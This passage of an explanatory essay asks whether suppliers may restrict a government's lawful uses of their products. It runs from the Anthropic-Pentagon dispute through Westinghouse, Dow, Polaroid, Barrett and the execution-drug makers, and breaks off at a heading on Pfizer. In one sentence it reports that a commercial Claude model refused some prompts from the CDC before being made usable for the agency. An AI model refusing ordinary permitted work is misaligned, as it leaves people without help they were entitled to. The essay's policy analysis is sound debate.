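# May private suppliers restrict lawful government uses of their products? From execution drugs to artificial intelligence

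## What is disputed when a supplier limits a government's lawful use

A use restriction is a limit that a supplier sets on what a buyer may do with its product. Such limits are common in ordinary trade. Companies restrict which countries or industries may have a technology, or keep it from children, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another seller, as Chatham House noted in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Use restrictions become publicly controversial when the buyer is a government and the use it wants is lawful, meaning that no law in force forbids it.

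The best-documented dispute of this kind involves drugmakers that barred the use of their medicines in American executions. The latest is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War). Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the two have been in court since March 2026.

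### The forms a restriction takes

The bluntest form of restriction is a refusal to deal, in which the company sells the government nothing. The company needs no promise from the buyer and doesn't have to monitor how its product is used, but it also blocks uses it has no objection to. A drug manufacturer that cut off a whole state because of executions in its prisons would cut off the state's hospitals too. Anthropic has refused to deal with some private customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

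A manufacturer that sells through wholesalers can impose a narrower restriction. It keeps selling the product, but its contracts forbid the wholesalers to resell it to named buyers, such as prisons. Drugmakers relied on these terms, which are known as distribution controls. The manufacturer may never deal with the government at all, and the restriction depends on every firm in the supply chain complying.

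A company can also sell to the government directly and have it agree not to use the product in certain ways. The government then has the product and is physically able to break the agreement. Anthropic's limits on military use were an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), described them as purely contractual: the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

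Finally, the supplier can build the limit into the product. A developer can train an AI model to decline certain requests, or attach a monitor that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. These limits apply whether or not the buyer has agreed to them, and they can block uses that the supplier never meant to prevent. For example, the court recounts that in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

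When a government demands that a supplier drop a limit, how much it is asking for depends on whether the limit is built into the product or only written into the contract. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that training shapes a model so thoroughly that removing its safety features produces a different system, with unpredictable behaviour. On their view, a government that demands an AI system without its built-in controls is asking for much more than one that demands the system as it is. That seems right for built-in limits, but the argument is weaker for limits that exist only in a contract, because deleting a clause gives the buyer permission without changing the product.

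### Legal right, moral permission and legitimacy

Arguments about these restrictions tend to conflate three separate questions. The first is whether a supplier has a legal right to refuse, which a court can settle. The second is whether refusing is morally permissible, which depends on factors such as how bad the use is, how closely the supplier would be contributing to it, and who suffers if the product does not arrive. The third is whether a private body can legitimately have this much effect on public policy.

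When critics call a company's influence illegitimate, they mean that nobody gave the company the right to settle the matter, though in everyday speech the word can mean little more than "illegal" or "unreasonable". Voters did not choose the company and cannot remove it, and the people affected by its decision had no say in it. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the underlying problem as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do.

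This claim about legitimacy concerns whether power is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense of legitimacy from a descriptive one, made influential by the sociologist Max Weber, which refers to what people believe about those in power. A poll in which most people sided with a company would be evidence of what people believe, but it would not settle whether the company's power is justified. The philosopher John Rawls held that even legitimate institutions can be unjust. A legislature may therefore have the right to decide on a policy and still decide badly, while a company that understands the issue better has no standing to decide it for everyone.

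The idea of legitimacy is difficult to apply to companies. Philosophers developed it mainly for states, which issue commands and back them with force, and a firm that declines to sell something commands nobody. A defender of the firm could therefore say that the question of legitimacy never arises. This looks correct if the company has a dozen competent rivals, but it is much less convincing if the government can't get the product anywhere else, because the refusal then has nearly the same practical effect as a ban. The answer therefore depends heavily on substitutability, meaning how easily the government can find an adequate replacement.

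Court rulings do not settle all of these questions. When Judge Rita Lin first ruled for Anthropic in March 2026, she said the issue was the government's response to the dispute, not the underlying policy debate, The Daily Beast reported. Critics of the company can also concede the legal point and still object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a vendor supplying something critical to military missions while keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders are then unsure what they can count on. On this view, an outright refusal is less troubling than a sale with conditions, since a government that knows it has no supplier can at least plan for that.

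### Lawful use and democratic authorisation

A use can be lawful without being democratically authorised. Democratic authorisation means that voters or their elected representatives have approved the particular policy. For example, a state legislature authorises lethal injection when it enacts the death penalty and prescribes that method. Many uses of new technology lack this authorisation because no legislature has considered them.

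Amodei emphasizes the example of surveillance. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. Amodei, who is a party to the dispute, argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with the technology. But he also mentions in the same statement that members of both parties in Congress oppose the data purchases. At least some legislators therefore know about them, and the lack of a ban could equally be a deliberate choice. The legal gap is clearer for autonomous weapons. US policy on them rests largely on general Pentagon guidance about "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than statutory limits, according to an article in DefenseScoop (2026), a defence technology news site.

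The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, passed over this distinction when he called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported his argument that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Where Congress has passed nothing on the point, there is no decision by Congress for the company to override or for the Department to carry out. Still, legislatures often give the executive broad powers on purpose, and an elected president answers to voters for how officials use them. A use that Congress never discussed may therefore have more democratic backing than a vendor's preference.

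Several commentators have therefore applied the complaint about legitimacy to both parties. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that ad hoc bargaining is taking the place of legislation, and an article from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the terms as the work of "some men in a room". Senator Thom Tillis, a member of the Armed Services Committee, told Axios that Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could result in mass surveillance (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026). O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, goes further and proposes that the executive obtain congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Under such a rule, Congress would expressly authorise some uses that are now only lawful, and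 a supplier that still refused them would be opposing a congressional vote.

### The legal default in the United States

American law normally lets a seller choose its customers. The main source is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Federal prosecutors had charged a manufacturer that announced resale prices in advance and refused to deal with wholesalers and retailers that did not follow them. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the principal antitrust statute, did not prevent this where there was no intent to create or maintain a monopoly. It distinguished the case from one in which a manufacturer sold under agreements that bound dealers to its prices. *Colgate* therefore applies more directly to a plain refusal to sell than to distribution controls, which work by agreement. The Court later applied the same freedom to a buyer, a grocery wholesaler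 that had threatened to stop buying from a supplier.

In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the Court repeated *Colgate*'s words about a trader's "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal" but added that the right to refuse to deal is not unqualified. Its leading example of an exception involved ski resorts. The owner of three of the four mountains at Aspen withdrew from a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price, which suggested that it would give up income to damage a competitor. Exceptions of this type protect competition between rivals, so it is hard to see how they would help a prison system or an army that only wants to buy a supplier's product. The Court also said exceptions should be few, partly because judges who force one firm to deal with another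 must then set the price, quantity and other terms, which they are badly placed to do.

Suppliers are free to refuse unless a statute requires them to supply. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed such a duty on Verizon by requiring established local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors.

Governments have a similar freedom as buyers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), seven iron and steel producers challenged the minimum wages that the Secretary of Labor had set for firms selling to the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue. It reasoned that the government is as free as any private business to produce its own supplies, choose whom it buys from and set the terms. Congress had required minimum wages to keep public money from going to sweatshops, just as some suppliers set terms of sale to avoid supporting uses they disapprove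 of.

A company has no right to government business on its own terms, and a government has no general right to buy a company's goods on terms the company rejects. The law is less settled on what a government may do beyond buying elsewhere. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the Department of War was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to action under a different statute.

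### The two opposing claims

Those who object to suppliers' limits start from the principle that elected authorities decide public policy. Citizens disagree about war, punishment and surveillance, and elections let them settle these disagreements with one vote each and a chance for the losers to try again. A supplier that withholds something the government needs gains a second say through its market position, and voters cannot take it away. If every essential supplier may act on its convictions, the public can do only what the owners of a few firms will tolerate. Lee and colleagues sharply criticise the Pentagon's behaviour but still agree that accountability for military conduct runs through Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not through vendors' contracts. The principle applies whether or not the government's policy is good. Anyone who applauds a company for refusing to help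 with executions has to consider that another may refuse, just as sincerely, to supply refrigerators for a public vaccination programme.

The opposing claim is that no one should have to help do what they think is wrong. A law that permits the government to do something does not entitle it to anyone's help in doing it. People who knowingly supply the means for a wrong bear some responsibility for it, even when the act is legal. Philosophers call this complicity. Governments have lawfully done things that almost everyone now condemns. Refusal also leaves the government free to pursue the policy, make the product itself or find a willing seller. Amodei takes this position when he writes that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Department's terms, while accepting the Department's prerogative to choose other contractors. He also argues that current AI is too unreliable for fully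 autonomous weapons, a reason to refuse that someone with no moral objection could share. Whether a company, and not only the people in it, can have a conscience is also disputed.

A supplier can refuse to sell and the government can still carry out its decision, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Suppose the council of a lakeside town votes to cull its geese with a poisoned bait, which the law allows. The only company that makes the bait thinks the cull is cruel and refuses to sell. The refusal is legal, and most people would grant that the company's owners may keep out of what they regard as cruelty. Yet a firm that nobody in the town elected has blocked the council's vote, and residents could fairly call that illegitimate. Suppose instead that six companies make the bait and this one refuses because its owner has a grudge against the mayor. The refusal is still legal and looks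 morally shabby, but the council buys from another firm and the cull goes ahead. Or suppose the company had already signed a contract to deliver, and pulled out when it learned that the bait kills slowly. It would probably lose in court, though its moral case might be the strongest of the three.

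## Suppliers that refused or obliged governments, 1888 to 2009

The question of what a supplier owes a government is older than lethal injection. Four companies faced it between the 1880s and the 2000s. Dow Chemical supplied what the government wanted and explained why. A generator maker, a camera company and a gunmaker refused, for very different reasons.

### Westinghouse and the electric chair

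In June 1888 Governor David Hill of New York signed a law that made electrocution the state's method of execution. American Heritage quotes the law as calling for "a current of electricity of sufficient intensity to cause death". Thomas Edison's company, which used direct current, was then competing to light American cities with George Westinghouse's, which used alternating current. Alternating current ran at a higher voltage and suited large networks better. *First Execution by Electric Chair*, an account of the first case under the law, describes how Edison worked through proxies to get the state to use alternating current for executions, hoping to turn the public against his rival's system.

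The state's superintendent of prisons hired Harold Brown, who had publicly attacked alternating current, to supply and install the apparatus. Westinghouse refused to sell Brown generators, but he got three anyway. According to the scholar Richard Moran, whose account appears in Miskell's *Executions in Auburn Prison, Auburn, New York*, Thomson-Houston, another competitor of Westinghouse, obtained them through a Boston dealer in used dynamos, with Edison helping behind the scenes.

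The state's purchase was unusual. On 27 March 1889 Brown wrote to Edison that New York had authorised him to buy the machines. He would have to spend $7,000 to $8,000, partly on converters and lamps that the state would not pay for. He wanted $5,000 to complete the purchase and run a public efficiency test that would "head off investors" from Westinghouse, and Thomson-Houston would appear to be behind it all. A transcript is in the Edison Papers at Rutgers University, filed with Hastings's *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co* (1889). By May, Brown could report in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* that the state had bought three Westinghouse dynamos. The Elmira Gazette remarked on 25 May that Edison had told a reporter all the electrical suppliers had agreed not to sell generators for executions, and that the state had still got its machines without difficulty.

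Westinghouse argued in letters to newspapers that alternating current was safe for everyday use. This argument did not oppose the death penalty itself, but the company's lawyers appealed on behalf of William Kemmler, the first man due to die in the electric chair, and argued that electrocution was cruel and unusual punishment. Time's *The execution of William Kemmler* recounts that Edison assured the court that death would be quick and painless, that the courts rejected Kemmler's appeals, and that the state executed him on 6 August 1890.

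Westinghouse's motive looks commercial, but the threat to its business was real. In an April 1889 letter to George Westinghouse, Brown was already citing New York's choice of current against the company. A manufacturer can reasonably object to having the state advertise its product as a killing machine. The refusal failed because generators last for years and buyers can resell them, so Westinghouse could not control machines it had already sold. Prisons turned to middlemen again after 2010, when drugmakers refused to supply them.

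### Dow and napalm

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. The US military had used it since the Second World War, and in 1965 the New York Times called napalm bombs "conventional ordnance", according to HistoryNet. That year the Air Force wanted a new version containing polystyrene, a plastic that Dow Chemical made in large quantities. The government asked Dow to bid, and Dow won a contract. The other producers dropped out, and by 1967 Dow was the only company still making napalm.

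In January 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* published colour photographs of mutilated Vietnamese victims, as the Global Nonviolent Action Database recounts in *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*. Students picketed Dow's recruiters across the country and sometimes physically blocked job interviews. Dow's president, H. D. Doan, answered them later that year in the company's magazine, *The Dow Diamond*. He wrote that the napalm contract had brought in about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of Dow's sales, and would bring in a smaller share in 1967. He said Dow made napalm because a company should produce what soldiers need in wartime if it can.

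Critics compared Dow to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they were "only following orders". Doan replied that the American government, unlike Hitler's, was "representative of and responsive to the will of the people", and that Dow had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said the company would find it impossible not to support the nation's leaders as long as it saw them as honestly trying to solve very hard problems. It would stop if despotic leaders took the country away from its historic purposes, and it was willing to stand judgment if history proved it wrong.

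This is the clearest case for deference that any of the four companies made, but it is more conditional than the critics' comparison suggests. Doan defended deference on the grounds that the government was representative and that Dow believed the government's leaders were acting in good faith. He did not argue that a company must supply whatever the law permits. By reserving the right to judge the leaders' good faith, Dow accepted that it might sometimes refuse.

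Doan's reply to the Nuremberg comparison only partly succeeds. An elected government has a far better claim to decide on a war than a dictator has, but it can still use a weapon wrongly, and the weapon's suppliers contribute when it does. The protesters made this argument about napalm, which they considered immoral in itself and accused the military of using indiscriminately against civilians. Doan answered with a letter from the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, who denied the charge and described the precautions as "as painstaking as we can make them" without hampering operations. The letter is relevant evidence, but McNamara ran the department that was buying the napalm.

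Doan also quoted letters from soldiers who believed napalm had saved American lives. One enlisted man wrote that the war would not end if companies like Dow suddenly refused to make napalm. Doan took this as support for his position, but it also supports letting suppliers refuse, because a refusal that would not have ended the war would have left decisions about the war to the government.

The effect of a refusal by Dow would have depended on who else could make napalm. *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*, in International Business Times, describes the new version as a relatively simple mixture of benzene, polystyrene and gasoline. The Pentagon had sought bids from 17 polystyrene makers, according to *Dow Chemical's Best Known Product Was A Tragic Part Of American History*, from the radio station WFMK. Quaker organisers disputed that Dow was the sole source. Their plan, published by the Satyagraha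 Foundation as *Nonviolent Program to Stop Napalm Production*, cited an Army list of about ten primary and secondary suppliers. So the government could probably have replaced Dow, though perhaps not quickly, and a delay matters to troops already fighting. The firms that dropped out earlier didn't have to worry about causing a delay, because Dow was still a supplier.

The protests had little measurable effect at first. Doan said the company had lost no sales and had held more campus interviews than the year before. WFMK reports that Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, but according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the students did not achieve their practical goals.

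### Polaroid and South Africa's pass system

Under apartheid, every black South African had to carry a passbook, which the government used to control where they could live and travel. Police arrested 1,900 people a day under the pass laws, according to *Where's Your Pass?* (1970) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Supporters of the government defended the laws as the only way to stop foreign black workers from swamping the country.

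Polaroid sold the ID-2, a system that produced photographs for identity documents. In 1970 two African American employees, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, discovered that the South African government was using the company's products for the passbooks. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that Polaroid end its South African business, state its position on apartheid publicly and give its profits from the country to African liberation movements. On 27 October the movement called for a worldwide boycott.

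Polaroid at first denied the connection. In an internal memorandum that Science for the People quoted in *Actions at Polaroid*, a company official wrote that there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government was using the ID-2 to carry out apartheid. He said Polaroid sold the system only to an independent local distributor, Frank and Hirsch, for resale to industrial users. That was a weak basis for a denial, since a company that sells through an independent distributor may not know where its products end up.

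The company then sent four men to investigate, and announced what became known as the Polaroid Experiment. It banned all sales to the South African government, including the army and police, and promised better pay and training for black workers at its distributor. It publicised the plan with full-page advertisements in major newspapers and in 20 black weeklies. The workers wanted Polaroid to withdraw completely. Science for the People, in *Polaroid Fires Workers*, called the ban "just a ruse" because Polaroid was still supplying Frank and Hirsch. Polaroid fired Hunter and, by most accounts, Williams, although Jones notes that the company said Williams had resigned.

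The critics' worry about the distributor proved justified in 1977, when it became public that Frank and Hirsch had been selling film to the government for the passbooks, in breach of Polaroid's policy. According to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, Polaroid then cut its ties with the firm and ended all direct sales to South Africa. The ban had been too narrow to prevent this use because Polaroid kept supplying a distributor it did not adequately control.

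South African law required the passbooks. If lawfulness alone gave a government a claim on suppliers, Polaroid would have wronged South Africa by refusing to help make them. Few people would accept that. The case for deferring to public decisions depends on the public having had a say in them, and black South Africans, most of the population, could not vote for the parliament that imposed the passes. The government was no more answerable to them than Polaroid was, so officials could not complain that an unelected company had overruled the people.

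This reasoning needs limits, because no state is perfectly representative and a company could find an excluded group affected by almost any law it disliked. Vietnamese villagers had no vote in American elections, yet few would conclude that the United States therefore had no authority to fight any war abroad. South Africa was an extreme case because it denied most of its own population the vote and then passed laws to control them.

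### Barrett and the California police

Ronnie Barrett's company in Tennessee makes .50-calibre rifles, which can pierce armour from more than a mile away. Armies in dozens of countries use them, and some police forces own them. In 2002 the Los Angeles city council voted unanimously to prepare a ban on civilian ownership. At the meeting, a Los Angeles police officer displayed one of the department's Barrett rifles and endorsed the ban.

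Barrett was in the room, and when he got home he found that the department had sent him one of its rifles for repair. On 11 December he wrote to the police chief, William Bratton, that he would neither sell nor service rifles for "those seeking to infringe upon the Constitution". In the letter, which Capitalism Magazine reprinted as *What if Firearms Manufacturers Shrugged?* (2003), he also said that American police depended entirely on private gunmakers and that the city "may need to guard the manufacturing sources it has now". The department later collected the rifle unrepaired.

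In April 2003 Barrett urged a committee of the state Assembly to reject AB 50, a bill to ban the rifles across California, in a letter his company republished in *Looking Back* (2011). Supporters of the bill argued that terrorists could use the rifles against aircraft and fuel tanks. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed it on 13 September 2004, as the Violence Policy Center announced in *California Leads Nation in War on Terror* (2004). Barrett responded by refusing sales and service to every government agency in the state. In an open letter, which survives in a forum thread titled *Smith and Wesson Stops Selling in CA*, he argued that California had violated the Second Amendment, though he cited no court ruling to that effect, and that his company could not legally sell to lawbreakers.

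In 2013 the company extended the policy to New York after the state tightened its gun laws. In *Assault on Liberty* (2013), Barrett wrote that it "cannot be an accomplice with any lawbreaker", and he applied the refusal to individual officials who had voted for such laws. Dozens of other firms adopted similar policies. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the gun industry's trade association would not promote the protest because companies that agree with one another to boycott a customer may break antitrust law. The agreement among electrical suppliers that Edison described in 1889 would raise the same problem today.

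*Some gun makers try to keep their guns out of police hands* (Marketplace, 2013) reported that John Grebert of the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police thought it unfortunate that any business believed it could "bully us", and was confident officers would still get what they needed. That was probably true for most guns but more doubtful for semi-automatic .50-calibre rifles. Sporting Shooter reported that New York City's police turned to Serbu Firearms, the only other maker, and that Serbu also refused. The boycotts did not persuade California's legislators, who kept the state's ban and passed further laws to enforce it in 2022, according to Giffords, a gun-control group.

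Polaroid's critics belonged to the radical left, while Barrett's admirers were gun-rights conservatives. Gun Owners of America, in *Barrett Firearms Deserves Our Support*, urged all gunmakers to follow Barrett's example. Both campaigns held that a company shares the guilt of a government it supplies. Both also served other interests. Barrett, for example, told CBS News in *Big Rifle A Terrorist Tool?* that his company would not exist without civilian sales.

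Political leanings aside, the cases still differ in what people objected to. Polaroid's workers objected to what the South African government did with Polaroid's products. Barrett had a similar objection to the Los Angeles police, who had used his rifle as a prop in a campaign to ban it. But he cut off every agency in California because of a law about what other people could own, not because of anything most of those agencies did with his rifles.

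### What a consistent rule would require

A consistent rule for judging these companies has to work for people who disagree about executions, the Vietnam War, apartheid and gun control.

A rule that companies must supply whatever the law allows would have required Westinghouse to sell Brown the generators, Barrett to repair the rifle, and Polaroid to help with the passbooks. Limiting the duty to representative governments would excuse Polaroid and bring the rule close to Doan's position, but Westinghouse would still have had to take part in a scheme that his competitors had designed to ruin him. The opposite rule, that a company may refuse anyone for any reason, would have allowed all three refusals and let Dow refuse too. It would also let the only remaining maker of something that soldiers urgently need withhold it until the legislature changed an unrelated law.

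A better rule would let companies stay out of uses they object to, but would place greater obligations on them when the government has few alternatives. It would also distinguish refusing to take part in a use from trying to force a change in some other policy. Under this rule, Westinghouse could refuse to equip the electric chair, whatever his motives, because the state could get machines elsewhere. Dow could have stopped making napalm if it gave the military time to find another producer. It could also keep making napalm, but then it had to answer for that choice, as Doan accepted. Polaroid owed the South African government nothing, and should have made sure much sooner that its distributor was obeying the ban.

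Barrett could decline to repair the rifle that the Los Angeles police had used for lobbying. His statewide ban is harder to defend, because it pressured lawmakers by withholding equipment from agencies that may have had no part in the law. The same objection would apply to a body-armour company that favoured gun control and cut off a state's police until the legislature banned assault rifles.

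## How drugmakers cut off execution drugs, 2009 to 2016

By 2009 lethal injection was the usual American method of execution, and most states gave the same three drugs in the same order. Sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, made the prisoner unconscious. Pancuronium bromide then paralysed the muscles, including those needed for breathing, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* traces the sequence to Jay Chapman, Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, who devised it in 1977 as a more humane alternative to the electric chair and the firing squad. Other states copied it, although no panel of pharmacologists had worked on it.

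If the anaesthetic fails, the prisoner suffocates while awake and feels the final injection, but is too paralysed to show it. Early supporters promised that prisoners would simply fall asleep. Lain (2026), a law professor, argues that this was never true and that prisoners have been dying slow, torturous deaths for five decades. States that reject her view still need an anaesthetic, because the Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments and using the other two drugs alone would be very hard to defend in court.

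Thiopental was also the drug whose supply was most vulnerable. Only one American company, Hospira of Illinois, made it. Hospitals were moving to newer anaesthetics, and thiopental made up less than 0.25 per cent of Hospira's sales, so the company could afford to stop making it. Prisons could not stockpile the drug for long because it keeps for only about two years, according to the news report *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure*. Unlike a state that owned a Westinghouse generator, a prison with thiopental in 2009 would need more by 2011.

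### Hospira and the plant in Italy

The shortage began as an ordinary manufacturing problem. In the summer of 2009, Hospira suspended production of the drug because its supplier, which federal records identify as Abbott Laboratories, had stopped making the active ingredient. Hospira planned to resume production at its plant in Liscate, near Milan, the only viable site according to the Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011).

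The Community of Sant'Egidio, a lay Catholic movement based in Rome that opposes the death penalty, held talks with Hospira's Italian subsidiary, which led to meetings with Italy's foreign minister and health ministry. The Italian authorities then insisted that Hospira control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", in the words of a company statement preserved in the Texas Death Penalty blog's *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011). Hospira consulted its wholesalers, concluded that it could not stop the drug from reaching prisons, and left the thiopental market on 21 January 2011.

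Hospira objected to the use of its drug in executions and had regularly told every state so. But in its statement, the company said it gave up trying to resume production because it feared that the Italian authorities would hold it liable if someone diverted the drug for executions. *Death Penalty Drugs* (Lain, 2013) instead presents Hospira's exit as its way of ending the misuse of its product.

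Some campaigners had asked for less than an end to production. In *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), Hands Off Cain welcomed an outcome that "far exceeds our expectations". The group would have been satisfied if Hospira had restricted the drug to medical use in its sales contracts and promised to keep the Italian product out of American prisons. Hospitals lost the drug as well as prisons, though most hospitals could use propofol, a newer anaesthetic, instead.

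### Britain changes its mind

While Hospira was not producing thiopental, California, Arizona and other states imported the drug from Dream Pharma, a small London company. Reprieve, a London human rights group that campaigns against the death penalty, backed a court case to stop the trade. On 28 October 2010, lawyers for a condemned American prisoner asked the British Business Secretary to control exports of the drug.

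He refused. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2010* (2010) says he opposed the death penalty but worried about delaying a medicine that patients in the US and elsewhere might need. He refused again on 12 November, adding that an order was unlikely to prevent any execution. Ten days later the High Court indicated that neither the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the common law obliged him to act.

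The department then asked American lawyers how much legitimate trade there was, and they all said that federal law did not then allow anyone to import thiopental for medical purposes. A control would therefore not harm American patients, and on 28 November the minister decided to impose one. The UK Human Rights Blog's *EU fundamental rights do not extend to US death row* (2010) pointed out that the campaigners had won politically but lost on the law, since the court had found no duty to block exports on the basis of how a buyer would use them. Britain imposed the control as a policy choice, and only once it believed that no patients would suffer. In April 2011 it extended the controls to other execution drugs.

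### Lundbeck and the distribution of pentobarbital

As thiopental ran out, states turned to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat seizures and vets use to put animals down. Its only American supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck, learned from reporters that Oklahoma had used the drug to execute three prisoners. A spokeswoman told Marris that this "contradicts everything we are in business to do". Lundbeck wrote to Oklahoma and other states in protest, but said it had no legal way to control how they used the drug.

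The protests had no effect. By the time Lundbeck acted in the summer of 2011, states had executed about a dozen prisoners with pentobarbital that year, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2011). Lundbeck could have stopped making the drug, as Hospira had done with thiopental, but patients needed it. In the company's survey of more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists, 90 per cent said that losing the drug would compromise emergency treatment for some convulsions, according to PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*.

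On 1 July 2011 Lundbeck chose distribution controls instead. Until then the factory had sold the company's pentobarbital to several distributors, which filled orders from any customer with the right federal and state licences without asking what the drug was for. Under the new system, which Lundbeck (2011) described in a press release, a specialty pharmacy shipped the drug directly to the hospital or treatment centre that had ordered it. Lundbeck reviewed every order before shipment and refused any from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Buyers also had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and promising not to pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission and not to make it available for capital punishment.

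These controls can fail in several ways. They don't affect drugs that prisons already have, and Texas had pentobarbital until September 2013, more than two years after Lundbeck's announcement. They also rely on buyers to keep their word. Before the controls, Oklahoma's prison service got its pentobarbital from a pharmacist whose name it kept secret, apparently for cash and without a receipt. A pharmacist who made such a sale after signing Lundbeck's form would be breaking a promise, but Lundbeck could act only if it found out. A manufacturer's contracts cover only its own product, so they cannot stop a compounding pharmacy, which prepares drugs to order, from making its own version. Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, acknowledged that the company could not guarantee success.

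Controls can also keep a drug from people the manufacturer never meant to exclude. Riley notes in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* that drugmakers' efforts to stop executions made lethal medication harder to get for patients seeking physician-assisted suicide, some of whom turned to unregulated and dangerous alternatives.

### The European rule and Missouri's propofol

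The European Union already regulated trade in equipment for torture and execution. It banned exports of goods with no other practical use, such as gallows and electric chairs, and required authorisation to export some goods that also had legitimate uses. In December 2011 the European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011), added a class of barbiturate anaesthetics, including thiopental and pentobarbital, to the goods that required authorisation. It rejected a complete ban because these drugs had medical uses.

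The Commission said it adopted the rule because the EU wanted the death penalty abolished everywhere and because exporters had objected to their "involuntary association" with executions. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* also credits a year of lobbying by Reprieve, Amnesty International and others. The campaigners wanted the rule to cover any drug that a prison might use, but the Commission's narrower rule did not cover propofol, which is not a barbiturate.

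In 2012 Missouri adopted propofol as its execution drug. American hospitals and clinics used about 50 million vials of it a year, in about four-fifths of all procedures requiring an anaesthetic, according to *Propofol use in execution stirs concern* (Salter, 2013). The German company Fresenius Kabi made about 85 per cent of the supply in its European factories. It expected to need a separate licence for every shipment, each taking three to six months, if the EU added propofol to its export-control list.

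Fresenius Kabi therefore had a strong reason to keep its drug out of American prisons, whatever it thought of executions. The company took no public position on capital punishment, according to Pacific Standard's *Missouri Execution Could Kill Americans’ Access to Key Anesthetic*. In 2012 it told its American distributors not to supply prisons, and all 14 agreed.

One of them, Morris & Dickson of Louisiana, then sent a carton of 20 vials to Missouri's prison service by mistake. CHEManager's *Fresenius Kabi Blocked Shipments to U.S. Distributor After Drug Sent For Executions* (2013) recounts that Fresenius Kabi stopped supplying the distributor. A salesperson spent a day at the prison trying to get the vials back. A vice president of Morris & Dickson emailed the head of the prison service to beg for help, warning that the mistake would affect thousands of patients at more than 600 hospitals,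 but Missouri kept the vials for about 11 months. There was no shortage because Fresenius Kabi delivered to the hospitals directly. It resumed supplying the distributor after four and a half months and an audit. Fresenius Kabi supervised its distributor much more strictly than Polaroid had supervised its own in South Africa.

Missouri planned to execute Allen Nicklasson for murder on 23 October 2013, using propofol for the first time. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Gov. Nixon received health concerns over execution drug*, the German government's human rights commissioner, Markus Löning, wrote to Governor Jay Nixon that this would "almost certainly lead to strict export controls" and then a severe shortage. Missouri's anaesthesiologists warned that more than 15,000 hospitals, clinics and other facilities could lose their supply. Nixon supported the death penalty, but on 11 October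 he called off the execution and ordered the prison service to find another drug. Missourinet's *Nicklasson execution cancelled, Corrections Dept. returns stock of propofol* (2013) quotes him as wanting to make sure that "justice is served and public health is protected".

It is hard to know how close hospitals came to losing propofol. An EU spokeswoman said authorised exports for medical use would still be possible, and the most pessimistic forecasts came from a manufacturer and doctors who wanted Missouri to back down. Still, delaying most of the national supply by several months could easily have caused a shortage. The American Society of Anesthesiologists said earlier propofol shortages had led to medication errors and deaths.

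Missouri could fairly have replied that European officials, not the state, would be holding up the shipments. The British minister had refused to control thiopental while he thought patients might suffer, and anyone restricting propofol would have had to answer the same concern. But Missouri also knew about the danger to patients, and it could still look for another execution drug, whereas for many of propofol's medical uses its patients had no substitute.

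### Pfizer and the investors

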